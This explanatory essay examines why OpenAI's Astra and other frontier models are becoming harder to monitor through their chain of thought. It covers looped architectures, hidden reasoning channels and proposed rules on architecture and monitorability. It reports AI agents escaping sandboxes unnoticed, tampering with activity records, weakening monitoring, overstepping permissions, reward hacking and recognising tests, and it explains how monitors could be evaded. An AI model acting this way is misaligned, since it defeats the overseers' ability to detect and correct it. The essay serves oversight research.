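In September, Korbak attributed the fall in Astra's monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or a change in architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that intelligence explains the whole fall. Its author would have expected a no-text horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from the earlier trend, far below AISI's figure of 30 minutes. The commentary suggests several other possible causes, including recurrent depth and training data that now contains many descriptions of companies monitoring their models' reasoning.

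OpenAI returned to the question on 10 November 2026 with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, which examines pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. Инк, a Russian business magazine, reports that the study followed models from GPT-5 to Astra and found that they could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the steps. Greater capability, architectural choices, training methods and the desire to save computing power all contributed. Korbak gave fewer causes in September.

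A model can need less text because better pretraining lets it do more in one pass or because loops give it more steps. It can also learn to write less, either from penalties on long answers or from an older model's output.

Whether legible text can justify scaling depends heavily on the cause of the decline. If capability alone is responsible, each more capable model will be harder to monitor whatever its developer does, and scaling will erode the legibility used to justify it. If length penalties and loops cause a good part of the decline, a developer could give those up and keep more of the protection, but its models would be slower or more expensive. The November study's results suggest a mixture, so developers probably have some control over the decline but may not be able to stop it.

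OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse Astra's greater control in future models, and is also looking at ways to monitor a model's internal activity instead. Its safety report warns that if similar declines continue, the company will probably soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring "is progressively diminishing". Yet OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends more heavily on sandboxing (isolating a model from other systems) and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment.

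### AISI's findings across companies

Most of these figures come from OpenAI and concern its own models. AISI, which tests models from several companies before release, warned in its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

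One of those properties is controllability. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models did this better than older ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. This fits OpenAI's finding that length makes control harder. The finding is somewhat reassuring for long tasks, but less so for decisions a model can make in a paragraph.

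AISI also tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off succeeded in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, without naming its developer, succeeded in 32%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% figure measures how well the model does once it tries, so 16% better describes how often it would escape unnoticed when asked.

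The monitor never saw the reasoning, so this experiment can't show whether reading it would have helped. It does show that overseers can't simply rely on watching actions if the text stops being useful. OpenAI, by contrast, found that action monitors worked better on Astra, and the different results may come from the different tasks. In AISI's test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Short, simple misconduct was again the hardest to detect.

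Google DeepMind has acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, so the decline isn't confined to OpenAI. But the text has sometimes remained informative to a monitor during real misconduct. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity and to weaken the monitoring of internal work, and their reasoning was still transparent. METR found no evidence that they had altered the reasoning itself. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, Astra often recognised in writing what it was allowed to do and then went beyond it, according to Financial Express.

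AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself and expects that monitors may reliably catch fewer kinds of misbehaviour in future.

### From test scores to real concealment

A model with a high no-text horizon could do certain things without writing them down, and one with a high controllability score can shape its reasoning when asked. Hiding something without being told to takes more than either test requires. The model must have concealment as a goal, recognise what would look suspicious, and leave that out without first writing about doing so. In the controllability tests, the user's instruction supplies the goal and specifies how to shape the reasoning.

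Controllability may also be only weakly connected to successful evasion. Инк reports that in separate tests from OpenAI's November study, models with more control over their reasoning did not evade monitors more successfully. For that reason, the study treats controllability as an indirect indicator of risk. AISI limits its result to models that received explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. Astra's 60.9% does not measure the share of its reasoning that is deceptive.

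But the weakness of the proxy also undercuts the earlier good news, because low scores can't rule out concealment. OpenAI said in March that low control does not guarantee high monitorability, since a model can become harder to monitor in other ways, such as through training that penalises incriminating reasoning. The change between March and September does show that a barrier that seemed solid in one generation of models had largely disappeared a few generations later, at least for short chains. A developer that had used the March figures to justify scaling would have been relying on a property that its next models didn't keep.

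Researchers would learn more by testing monitors on spontaneous misbehaviour, but well-trained models rarely misbehave. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a reward-hacking rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, across 25 test scenarios. At that rate, collecting 100 natural examples would take about 12,500 runs. *Monitoring Monitorability* anticipated this problem and included neutral tests, such as whether a monitor can tell which theorem a model used. It found some evidence that results on these tests correlate with the ability to detect misbehaviour. That correlation could fail for a model that reasons openly about theorems but guardedly about sabotage, which is how *Astra is hard to monitor* interprets Astra's results.

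The tests also depend on the model behaving normally during them. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model that suspects it is being tested might hide less than usual to look honest, or deliberately do badly on a measure of no-text capability so that its developers underestimate what it can work out without text. In the second case, the measured horizon would be too short, and the developers would expect the model to write out plans that it can already make without writing them down.

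## OpenAI's Astra and the difficulty of saying which architectures count as legible

Applying an architecture trigger requires finding out how developers built a model and then deciding whether the design counts as legible. Both steps were difficult with Astra in September 2026.

On 1 September, two days before the release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique used to improve Astra's performance would also make less of the model's thinking visible. According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer.

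OpenAI has confirmed much less than that. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that the models use recurrence, and when Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited the looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible, and that Pachocki promised more details later. His post gives only the limit on depth.

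OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model, doesn't mention layers or loops in its section on data and training, and none of the updates that OpenAI listed during September concerns the architecture. Outsiders therefore don't know for certain that Astra loops. If it does, they don't know which layers it repeats, how many times, or whether OpenAI could raise the number of repeats after training. OpenAI also never published GPT-4's depth, so the baseline for "a factor of two" is unknown.

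Sebastian Raschka, who writes books and articles about how language models work, thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also fit an ordinary model with more layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops, assuming that the underlying stack has between half and all of GPT-4's layers. Four loops through a stack half as deep as GPT-4's would give exactly twice GPT-4's depth.

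### How a looped transformer works

Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, is a simple example because it loops its whole stack of layers exactly once. As Raschka describes it, the model produces a token like this:

1. It converts the text into embeddings, as any language model does.
2. It runs the embeddings through 22 layers, each with its own weights (the numbers it learned in training).
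3. It sends the result back to the first layer and runs the same 22 layers again.
4. It uses the result of the second run to choose a token.
5. It adds the token to the text and starts the next forward pass from there.

The layers do different work on the second run because they receive different inputs, even though their weights haven't changed. The model has an effective depth of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22. This saves memory but very little computation, since the model still performs 44 layers of calculations.

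A loop can also cover only part of the stack. In a four-layer example from Astral Codex Ten, the model goes through layers 2 and 3 three times. The full path is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the depth is eight. Some designs vary the number of loops so that the model uses more computation on difficult tokens than on easy ones.

Such a model can still write a readable chain of thought because of steps 4 and 5. In Coconut, the final hidden state replaces a token as the next input. In Nanbeige, the hidden state passes through the layers a second time for the same token, and then the model has to choose the next token as usual. Looping lets the model do more processing between tokens. If a plan takes 1,000 layers of processing, a 22-layer model has to write at least 45 tokens along the way, and the looped version at least 22.

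Limited computing power is part of the reason developers don't loop a model a thousand times and do without the text. Astral Codex Ten explains that every extra loop leaves less of a fixed computing budget for writing further tokens, and that models learn to use a chain of thought partly from the examples of human thinking in their training text. Nanbeige's developers found that a third run through the layers brought little improvement, slowed training and made it less stable.

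Loop counts in published models haven't risen steadily. Huginn, a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, used 32 loops on average in training. Ouro, a later model from ByteDance, uses four, and Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters and is the largest published looped model, uses two. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* takes much of this history from a language model's summary, and its author hadn't read most of the papers. It suggests that a low loop count is currently the economical choice, but nobody outside the companies knows if that holds for frontier models.

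### More layers, or a dial

Raschka argues that reusing layers doesn't in itself suppress a visible chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. If this extra computation makes a looped model write less, enlarging an ordinary model would have the same effect. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that many people consider Sol much less interpretable because it writes less. A more capable model may write less because it makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less.

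Looping does seem comparable to adding layers when two finished models have equal depth. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* agrees that a 32-layer model run twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model run once. Its author guesses that the looped model may be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights restricts what it can compute. But the comparison with enlarging a model is less reassuring than Raschka suggests, because larger models are also getting better at solving problems without text. If looping is equivalent to scaling, it has the same drawback.

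Looping may also add the kind of ability that overseers worry about most. Raschka describes a 2025 paper, *Beyond Parameters*, that tested memory and reasoning separately. Looping barely changed how much information a model could store, but it improved performance on multi-step maths problems. Adding loops therefore increases hidden reasoning in particular, whereas adding parameters also increases knowledge.

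Critics of OpenAI worried mostly about what would come after Astra. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt thought the news, if accurate, might be the worst thing yet to happen to AI safety. After Pachocki's reply, Greenblatt objected that a low depth was consistent with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. He asked whether a little extra training would let Astra make good use of many more loops, and whether the new design made depth much more natural to scale. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was among those who feared that OpenAI had started a race towards more deeply recurrent models.

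Huginn shows that such a dial is possible. It has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it, so with 8 loops its depth is 2 + 4 × 8 + 2 = 36 layers, and with 64 loops it is 260. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, and whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. An ordinary model's depth is fixed, and training a deeper one is slower and more expensive. But extra loops help only on some tasks. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a common-sense test mostly levelled off after about eight loops, while its maths and coding scores kept improving. Other looped models became unpredictable when run for more loops than they were trained on.

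The critics were also concerned that agents could fake records, as OpenAI's agents did with some of the records of their tool use when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Greenblatt argues that agents capable of extensive latent reasoning could have constructed a far more elaborate false account without revealing this in their written reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* judges that twice GPT-4's depth is not enough for a robust strategy of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be. An agent might also need less hidden reasoning than people had assumed, because it could use faked records to gain more unmonitored time and so wouldn't have to plan the whole escape in advance.

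I think Raschka is right that looping is a modest change if Pachocki's figure is accurate. I also think Greenblatt is right to ask what the same weights could do at another setting. They disagree partly about whether to judge a released model or the line of development it belongs to. Neither side dismisses monitoring. Pachocki and researchers from Redwood both contributed to the 2025 position paper that called for developers to preserve it, as the technology news site TNW (2026) points out.

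### A hidden path through stored numbers

The people in that dispute mostly counted loops per token. But a cap on loops per token limits the longest hidden chain of reasoning only if the chain can't continue into the next token. Whether it can depends on how the model stores its intermediate results.

A language model caches some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Nanbeige keeps a separate cache for each of its 44 steps. When the model processes a new token, the first step can use only what the first step produced for earlier tokens. What step 30 produced for those tokens can reach the first step only through the text, as in an ordinary transformer.

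Separate caches use a lot of memory, so a developer might make the loops share them. If the 60-layer model from the earlier depth calculations runs four times per token but has room for only two sets of stored numbers, loop 3 overwrites what loop 1 stored, and loop 4 overwrites loop 2's numbers. When the model begins the next token, loop 1 reads the numbers that loop 3 stored for the previous token. A result from late in one token's computation therefore enters the early part of the next token's computation without becoming text.

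The hidden chain can therefore gain two loops of depth with each token. Two loops of this model have a depth of 10,320, so over 1,000 tokens the chain could reach a depth of about 10 million, compared with 20,640 if each loop had its own cache. Both designs have the same cap of four loops per token. The model with shared caches would still have to write tokens to extend the chain, but the words could be irrelevant. In an earlier test, counting from 1 to 500 gave Astra extra room for parallel work. With shared caches, counting could also give a model room for a long sequence of dependent steps.

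A model with such a path may not have learned to use it. Sharing the cache can also reduce performance. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers tried sharing it between their two runs, which halved its size but produced a worse model, and they released the version with separate caches. OpenAI may also have kept the caches separate. Pachocki's post doesn't specify how OpenAI measured depth. If OpenAI used the definition from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the longest chain between interpretable points, his statement would rule out a long hidden path. If it counted the steps for a single token, there could still be one.

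Developers can also deliberately build a channel between tokens. Raschka describes one design from an August 2026 paper, the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes an ordinary token and then combines its embedding with the previous hidden state to form the next input. A base model of this kind with 1 billion parameters produced shorter reasoning on a maths test with the same or better accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions.

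Redwood Research warns that agents could also exchange hidden information by sharing parts of their caches, with only a small increase in measured depth. A limit on depth therefore wouldn't cover every hidden channel in a multi-agent system.

### Would the trigger have fired?

The simplest version of the trigger prohibits any recurrence in frontier models. If The Information's report is accurate, Astra would have set it off. Hashim notes that some critics want a norm against any step that weakens monitorability, because such a norm is hard to restore once a company breaks it. Kahn reports that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, called this one of the few red lines in the industry. A ban on loops would also stop developers from increasing the number of loops before they had a reason to do so.

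But this version of the rule treats designs differently even when they may be equally safe. It would prohibit a model that runs 22 layers twice but allow one with 44 separate layers. Astral Codex Ten imagines that OpenAI reached 180 layers through looping while Anthropic built 180 separate ones, and says nobody would have complained about Anthropic. A developer could also try to avoid the rule by giving each repetition slightly different weights, making it unclear whether the model repeats anything. A strict reading of "any recurrence" might also prohibit the small repetitive calculations in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Redwood considers harmless.

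A numerical limit on depth would treat looped and ordinary layers alike. Whether Astra exceeded it would depend on where the limit was set and how depth was counted. The researcher Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still relies primarily on text if no hidden path is longer than 100,000 serial operations. By his count, one forward pass of GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,064, based on its 96 layers, hidden size of 12,288 and maximum input of 2,048 tokens, so the same limit would allow only 12 loops.

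Suppose GPT-4 had 120 layers, a figure Astral Codex Ten uses only for illustration, and the same width and input length as the 60-layer example. Its depth under Redwood's formula would be 10,320, and a model twice as deep would reach 20,640. That model would exceed a limit of 17,000, the open-source maximum. It would be under a limit of 34,000, the rough ceiling Sheffield and colleagues expect for commercial models, and far under Roger's limit. So even someone who fully trusts Pachocki's ratio can't say whether Astra would set off a numerical trigger.

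A limit should also apply to the highest setting at which the trained model works well. Otherwise, a developer could pass the test at 8 loops and later run the model at 64. Finding that setting takes experiments as well as arithmetic. It is also unclear how low the limit must be to provide much protection. Experts on circuits told the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving that a bound on depth has to be very low to be useful. He considers a limit a "fake bound" if it allows a depth in the hundreds before the model writes a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* takes him to mean hundreds of layers.

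The last version would trigger when a model no longer needs text for long reasoning. This is closest to what overseers care about, which is whether a dangerous plan would have to appear in the chain of thought. Astra's results are mixed. It can do much longer tasks without text than earlier models could. In one example from the system card, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote legible text about sunlight on a wooden desk, which contained none of the reasoning, and still gave the right answer.

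Astra still seems to need text for harder tasks, so a trigger that applies only when a model needs no text at all would not have fired. One set at a no-text horizon of ten minutes probably would have, because *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes, although its wider range starts at 8. An ordinary transformer could also reach ten minutes with better training, so this trigger tests ability more than architecture. Developers could apply it only after training the model, when much of the money is already spent.

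Whether Astra counts as legible therefore depends on which version of the rule is used. Applying the ban on recurrence requires a fact that OpenAI hasn't confirmed, and applying the numerical limit requires a depth that it hasn't published. The test of ability can be applied without either, but it no longer assesses the design. A rule that developers agree on before they build a model would at least have to specify which version applies, how depth is counted, and who checks.

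### What made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI denied that the architecture was responsible for the fall in monitorability. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which fits Korbak's view that smarter models were the cause. OpenAI is more cautious in the system card. It is "quite confident" that no architectural change specifically caused Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it doesn't extend that claim to Astra's ability to solve problems without writing, or to monitorability as a whole.

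There is some support for the narrower claim. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its reasoning rose along with its ability to work without text, which one would expect extra depth to improve. OpenAI's November study also included architectural choices among the causes. Astra's control increased especially during reinforcement learning, and a change in layers before training can't by itself explain a later increase, but the design could have made that increase easier to learn.

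*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that Astra's gains without written reasoning were clearest on tasks that require serial reasoning. Compared with GPT-5.5, Astra's score rose from 44% to 100% on causal reasoning and from 59% to 99% on puzzles about what different people believe, but only from 81% to 89% on multiple-choice school exams. Loops should produce roughly this pattern if they improve reasoning more than memory, but better training could produce it too. GPT-5.5 also had less room to improve on the exams, and Astra gained only 6 percentage points on sudoku, which needs plenty of serial reasoning.

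*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate, based on measurements of open models, that multiplying the number of layers by 1.3 doubles the no-text horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to roughly 19. This is within the best-guess range for Astra, but I wouldn't put much weight on the match, because the models behind the estimate also differed in other ways, loops probably help less than new layers, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how Astra's depth compares with GPT-5.5's.

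A controlled experiment could separate the causes much better. OpenAI could train four smaller models, two with loops and two without, using Sol's training methods for one model in each pair and Astra's for the other. If monitorability fell in both models trained with Astra's methods, the training would be the likely cause. If it fell in both looped models, the likely cause would be the loops. If it fell only in the looped model trained with Astra's methods, the likely cause would be the combination. The models would need similar overall ability, because a more capable model may write less regardless of its design.

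Such comparisons are feasible at a reasonable size. *SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka discusses, compared looped and ordinary models of up to 54 billion parameters, matching them closely on amount of computation, parameter count and cache. It estimated that looped models needed 6.8–18% less training compute to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. That saving gives companies a reason to use loops, but *SMELT* did not test whether the looped models' reasoning was harder to monitor.

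Redwood Research proposes a test that doesn't require a new pair of models each time. Developers would compare a model's gain in overall ability with its gain when it writes no reasoning, and check both against the historical trend. Suppose a 10-point gain in overall ability usually came with a 6-point gain without written reasoning. A new design that gained 10 points overall but 12 without written reasoning would have added an unusual amount of hidden ability. If the developer had also changed the training, the test wouldn't show whether the design or the training was responsible.

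Redwood also wants developers to train models to carry out harmful side tasks covertly, then test whether monitors catch them and compare the results across architectures. The tests would need to include internal prototypes, since a company can abandon a hard-to-monitor design more easily before scaling it up. Companies would publish the findings and give outside experts the unredacted results.

Public information about depth falls well short of this. Google DeepMind has published bounds for its open Gemma models, but not for its frontier models, and OpenAI has given a ratio without the number or method behind it. Redwood suggests reporting a model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated the same way. Outsiders could then check a numerical limit without learning the full design. An independent evaluator could verify the figure by interviewing employees, if those employees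 also had a way to report a false one.

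## Rules on architecture compared with rules on measured monitorability

OpenAI has made one promise about future models that doesn't depend on how anyone counts layers. In Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the company says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. An outcome rule lets development continue only while measured monitorability stays above a stated level. This promise is an early form of such a rule, but OpenAI hasn't stated the level.

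People at OpenAI disagree on whether the industry needs a rule on measured monitorability or a rule on architecture. Korbak wants developers to commit to never training a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable model at frontier scale, though he doesn't consider Astra such a model. His colleague Micah Carroll wants shared bounds on monitorability itself. An employee who posts as roon calls "neuralese" a taboo that stops people from thinking, and argues that developers should preserve monitorability, eventually through interpretability (methods for reading a network's internal numbers). He expects these methods to match chain-of-thought monitoring within a year, but Greenblatt doubts this. The most detailed argument about the two kinds of rule took place in 2026 on the forum LessWrong, under a short post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger.

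### Hubinger's outcome rule

Hubinger asked how best to ban neuralese and training against the chain of thought, but the rule he proposed bans neither. He thinks both are bad almost entirely because they make it easier for a model to hide sophisticated sabotage from auditors and monitors. Defenders of these methods mostly deny that they do this. Some argue that grading the reasoning could encourage a model to write more of it down, and others that interpretability will let overseers audit hidden reasoning. Hubinger replies that if these defenders are right, they should be able to show it in tests.

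Under his rule, companies would agree to test each model before using it internally:

1. The testers give the model an ordinary main task, such as a coding job, and a difficult harmful side task.
2. They prompt or train the model to complete the side task without alerting a monitor. Researchers call this elicitation, because it is meant to bring out the model's full ability.
3. A monitor of similar capability watches the model, using any interpretability methods that the company uses in practice.
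4. If the model can complete the sabotage without getting caught, the company doesn't use it.

The test measures what a model could do if it tried, so it can block a model that would never choose sabotage. The rule also covers internal use, but not training. Even so, a company that can't use its newest model loses much of the benefit of building it, including help with building the next one.

A blocked company can either improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. Suppose the agreed limit is 5%, and a new model evades the monitor in 20% of attempts. If the company adds a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and the rate falls to 2%, it may go ahead. The same rule applies to models that reason entirely in text. If their chains of thought stop being informative as models grow, the company has to find another way to monitor them before it can use larger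 ones. Hubinger would start with something short of a full ban, such as a joint statement from the companies or a call for legislation.

One commenter liked the proposal because terms like "neuralese" seem too vague for binding rules, and because ordinary scaling also increases how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Another reached nearly the opposite conclusion because he thought architectures with unlimited hidden reasoning were less likely to be the problem than garbled text, at perhaps 25%, but could quickly become much more dangerous. These architectures also have a precise mathematical definition, so a ban on them is feasible.

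Hubinger considers elicitation the trickiest part of his rule. Too little makes a capable model look harmless, while too much may teach a model to beat one particular monitor through practice it would never get outside the test. For now, he would simply train models on the sabotage tasks, which he expects them to still fail. Later, he would match the pressure to evade monitors in the test to the pressure in the model's real training.

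That last step requires accurate records of the real training. After the accidental exposures at Anthropic that Redwood Research describes, a tester who relied on the company's stated policy would have applied no matching pressure, making the test too easy to pass. Applying an outcome rule therefore requires knowing how the developer trained the model, even though the rule is meant to cover only the result.

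### The case for deciding before training

The longest reply to Hubinger supports his rule over no commitment, but argues for adding a commitment not to train neuralese models. Its main argument is that once a company has trained such a model, it is hard to prevent its release. By then, many people have worked hard on the model and have several strong incentives to release it. If the sabotage tests go badly, they can argue that the elicitation was unfair or that the test setting doesn't resemble the model's real work. If the company improves its monitor, someone has to decide whether the improvement is enough, and the reply predicts that this decision will be biased towards deployment every time.

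According to the reply, companies also probably wouldn't undo the damage as Hubinger suggests, because changing the architecture means paying for the training run again. A company would more likely settle for a halfway measure, such as a little extra training to "fix" monitorability, and people would argue again about whether that was enough. Under an architecture rule, the same people would have that argument while the design was still a plan or a small prototype.

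Astra's release is roughly what this argument predicts. OpenAI measured a serious fall in monitorability, described it candidly and released the model. But no outcome rule with a stated limit was in force, so the case doesn't show that a company would break or bend one.

A counter-argument in the same thread is that it is easier to get a technique removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. Without that evidence, people who want to use the technique can call the danger speculative. The reply is that evidence helps but may come too late. A new architecture might make little immediate difference to what a model can do without text, but make that ability grow faster from one generation to the next.

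Suppose the no-text horizon starts at 4 minutes and doubles with each generation of ordinary models but grows 2.5-fold per generation with a new architecture. The horizons would be 8 and 10 minutes after one generation, and 32 and 62.5 minutes after three. The estimate for Astra ranged from 8 minutes to an hour, so measurements that imprecise could not detect the first difference and might not detect the second. By the third generation, the company would also have built much of its other work around the new architecture.

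The reply's second argument is that a chain of thought can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test for, so relying on tests alone would make a model look safer than it is. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this. Greenblatt, who took part, says the investigators relied heavily on chains of thought to find out what roughly 1,200 agents had done and why. That question is much more open-ended than whether a monitor can spot a planted sabotage task.

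The reply adds that neuralese might make scheming itself more likely, but it doesn't explain how. If so, Hubinger's test would not detect the increase, because the test measures whether a model can hide sabotage, not whether it would try to.

I think the argument about timing is the strongest reason for an architecture rule, but it doesn't show that the rule would be enough. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objects to building any agreement on legible chains of thought because he thinks the technique will eventually fail and is an unsound basis for safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answers that this is no reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. His answer supports an architecture rule as a temporary measure but leaves open what developers should do as the text becomes less informative on its own.

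### Inspecting a design

To enforce an architecture rule, an inspector needs to know the model's design, its training recipe and the configuration the company intends to run. The company might change that configuration after the inspection by increasing the number of loops, giving the model a memory made of hidden states, or letting copies of the model exchange hidden states. A single inspection before training would miss all of these changes, so the rule has to require another inspection whenever the configuration changes.

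A developer could meet the definition of a readable checkpoint with a model whose reasoning is still hard to read. Some experimental models, called text diffusion models, write and revise a large block of text in parallel instead of adding one token at a time. Under Redwood Research's definition, each revision counts as a readable checkpoint if it passes only ordinary tokens to the next. But Redwood suspects that such a model's reasoning would be substantially harder to read than an ordinary chain of thought, because the intermediate drafts are likely to look garbled.

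One possible repair is to count a step as readable only if the model outputs a small amount of information there, say one token or one sentence. Redwood also considered using this limit alone, without requiring the tokens to come from human language. That version would be much easier to specify formally, but a model could satisfy it while reasoning in invented tokens. A developer could also have one forward pass store thousands of bits in the cache and have the next several thousand passes only read them out. Each pass would stay under the limit, but the system as a whole would work as if there were no limit. Preventing this would require further limits on how computation is spread across tokens, which could interfere with legitimate uses such as controlling robots.

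Even a perfect definition would miss omission, obfuscation and growing no-text capability, since none of them increases depth.

The rule could also ban grading the chain of thought, but it is becoming harder to say where the chain of thought ends. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of those messages. For example, an agent might pause halfway through a problem to write another agent a note about its plan. The ban would apply if the note counts as reasoning, but someone should probably grade it if it counts as output.

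### Inspecting a trained model

A rule on measured monitorability requires a finished model, a set of tasks, a monitor, an elicitation method and a passing score. A developer who chooses all five has considerable control over the result. OpenAI used its own tests and its own monitor for *Monitoring Monitorability*, which is normal for research. But a company enforcing a rule on itself would have a reason to prefer tests that its next model passes.

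A rule based on average scores can pass a model that is hard to monitor when it matters most. Suppose the rule requires an average monitorability score of 0.80 over 20 tests. A model that scores 0.88 on 18 harmless tests and 0.20 on two sabotage tests averages 0.812 and passes. This is a realistic worry because Astra's losses seem to have occurred mostly in tests where a model has something to hide. A separate minimum score for each kind of dangerous behaviour would prevent this.

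The rule also has to specify what counts as catching the model. OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage a coding project undetected and compared several monitors, including its production system, which used the same alert priorities as for real incidents. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that, given a step-by-step guide to the sabotage, Astra was good at avoiding the highest-priority alerts but worse at avoiding those one level down. So whether Astra passes such a test may depend on whether someone reads the lower-priority alerts soon enough to intervene.

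A small test can mislead even if the monitor catches every attempt. A model that evades the monitor 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of being caught in all 100 of 100 attempts (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). If 1,000 copies of it later attempted sabotage once each, about 30 would evade the monitor.

A model that recognises the test is a harder problem. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoder, a tool with two parts. One describes a model's internal state in English, and the other rebuilds the state from that description. Anthropic trains both to make the rebuilt state match the original. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer who planned to shut it down. It refused on ethical grounds and never wrote that this might be a test, but the tool's descriptions of its internal states included "safety evaluation context".

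In ten of the 16 evaluations to which Anthropic applied the tool, it detected signs in more than 5% of cases that the model recognised the test. In most of the 16, the model almost never said so. The tool's descriptions may be partly wrong, because training rewards them for helping to rebuild the state, whether or not they are true. But the results at least cast doubt on using the written reasoning to check whether a model treats a test as real.

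A model that recognises a test can change the result. The Decoder also reports on a study by OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research, in which models took more covert actions after their reasoning was edited to remove the suspicion that they were being tested. In a monitorability test, a model could try to look safe by making a clumsy attempt at sabotage and getting caught on purpose. Training the model to succeed at the sabotage makes this pretence harder to maintain, which is one reason Hubinger's rule includes elicitation.

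Outside testers could reduce the developer's influence, but they need time with the finished model. Before Astra's release, AISI could not finish testing whether the model could evade monitors while working as an agent. Testing can also be dangerous because it involves running a capable model before anyone knows whether they can control it, a risk that inspecting only the design avoids. Winter notes that Google's Gemini broke out of a third-party testing environment in 2026 and hacked several companies.

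### Publishing the evidence

Both inspections require information that companies mostly keep private. Fortune (2026) reports that Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard, since other companies might go further than OpenAI had, and told him it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will.

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research proposed a system of disclosure that covers both architecture and monitorability. It would apply to every general-purpose model inside a company, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. Companies would publish:

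- The opaque serial depth of these models, including the deepest one in regular use and those that employees use most, with the method of calculation.
- Whether agents communicate through hidden states, store shared memories in them or receive parts of each other's caches.
- What the company knows about how monitorability varies with architecture and training, along with the results of its stress tests.
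- A policy that explains which architectures the company regards as a threat to monitorability, what evidence would show that such an architecture is acceptable, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability.
- Roughly how much computing power and how many researchers it devotes to the architectures it regards as a threat.

Third parties would verify the depth figures, check the company's account of its experiments, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. Redwood suggests doing this about every six months, and possibly also whenever a new design or training method makes a near-frontier model significantly deeper.

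The stress tests would elicit sabotage with methods of increasing strength, from a one-line prompt to an optimised prompt to training, to give a range of results instead of one number. Redwood also wants researchers to study misbehaviour from real use. They would look for the largest reasoning steps the model left unwritten and check whether a weaker but trusted monitor would have noticed what the model was doing.

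Redwood Research explicitly treats depth as a complement to measuring monitorability and no-text capability, not a replacement for either. Depth is fairly easy to specify, but researchers haven't settled which tasks or how much elicitation a monitorability test should use. Redwood also suspects that reasoning will be easier to keep legible through training if depth stays low.

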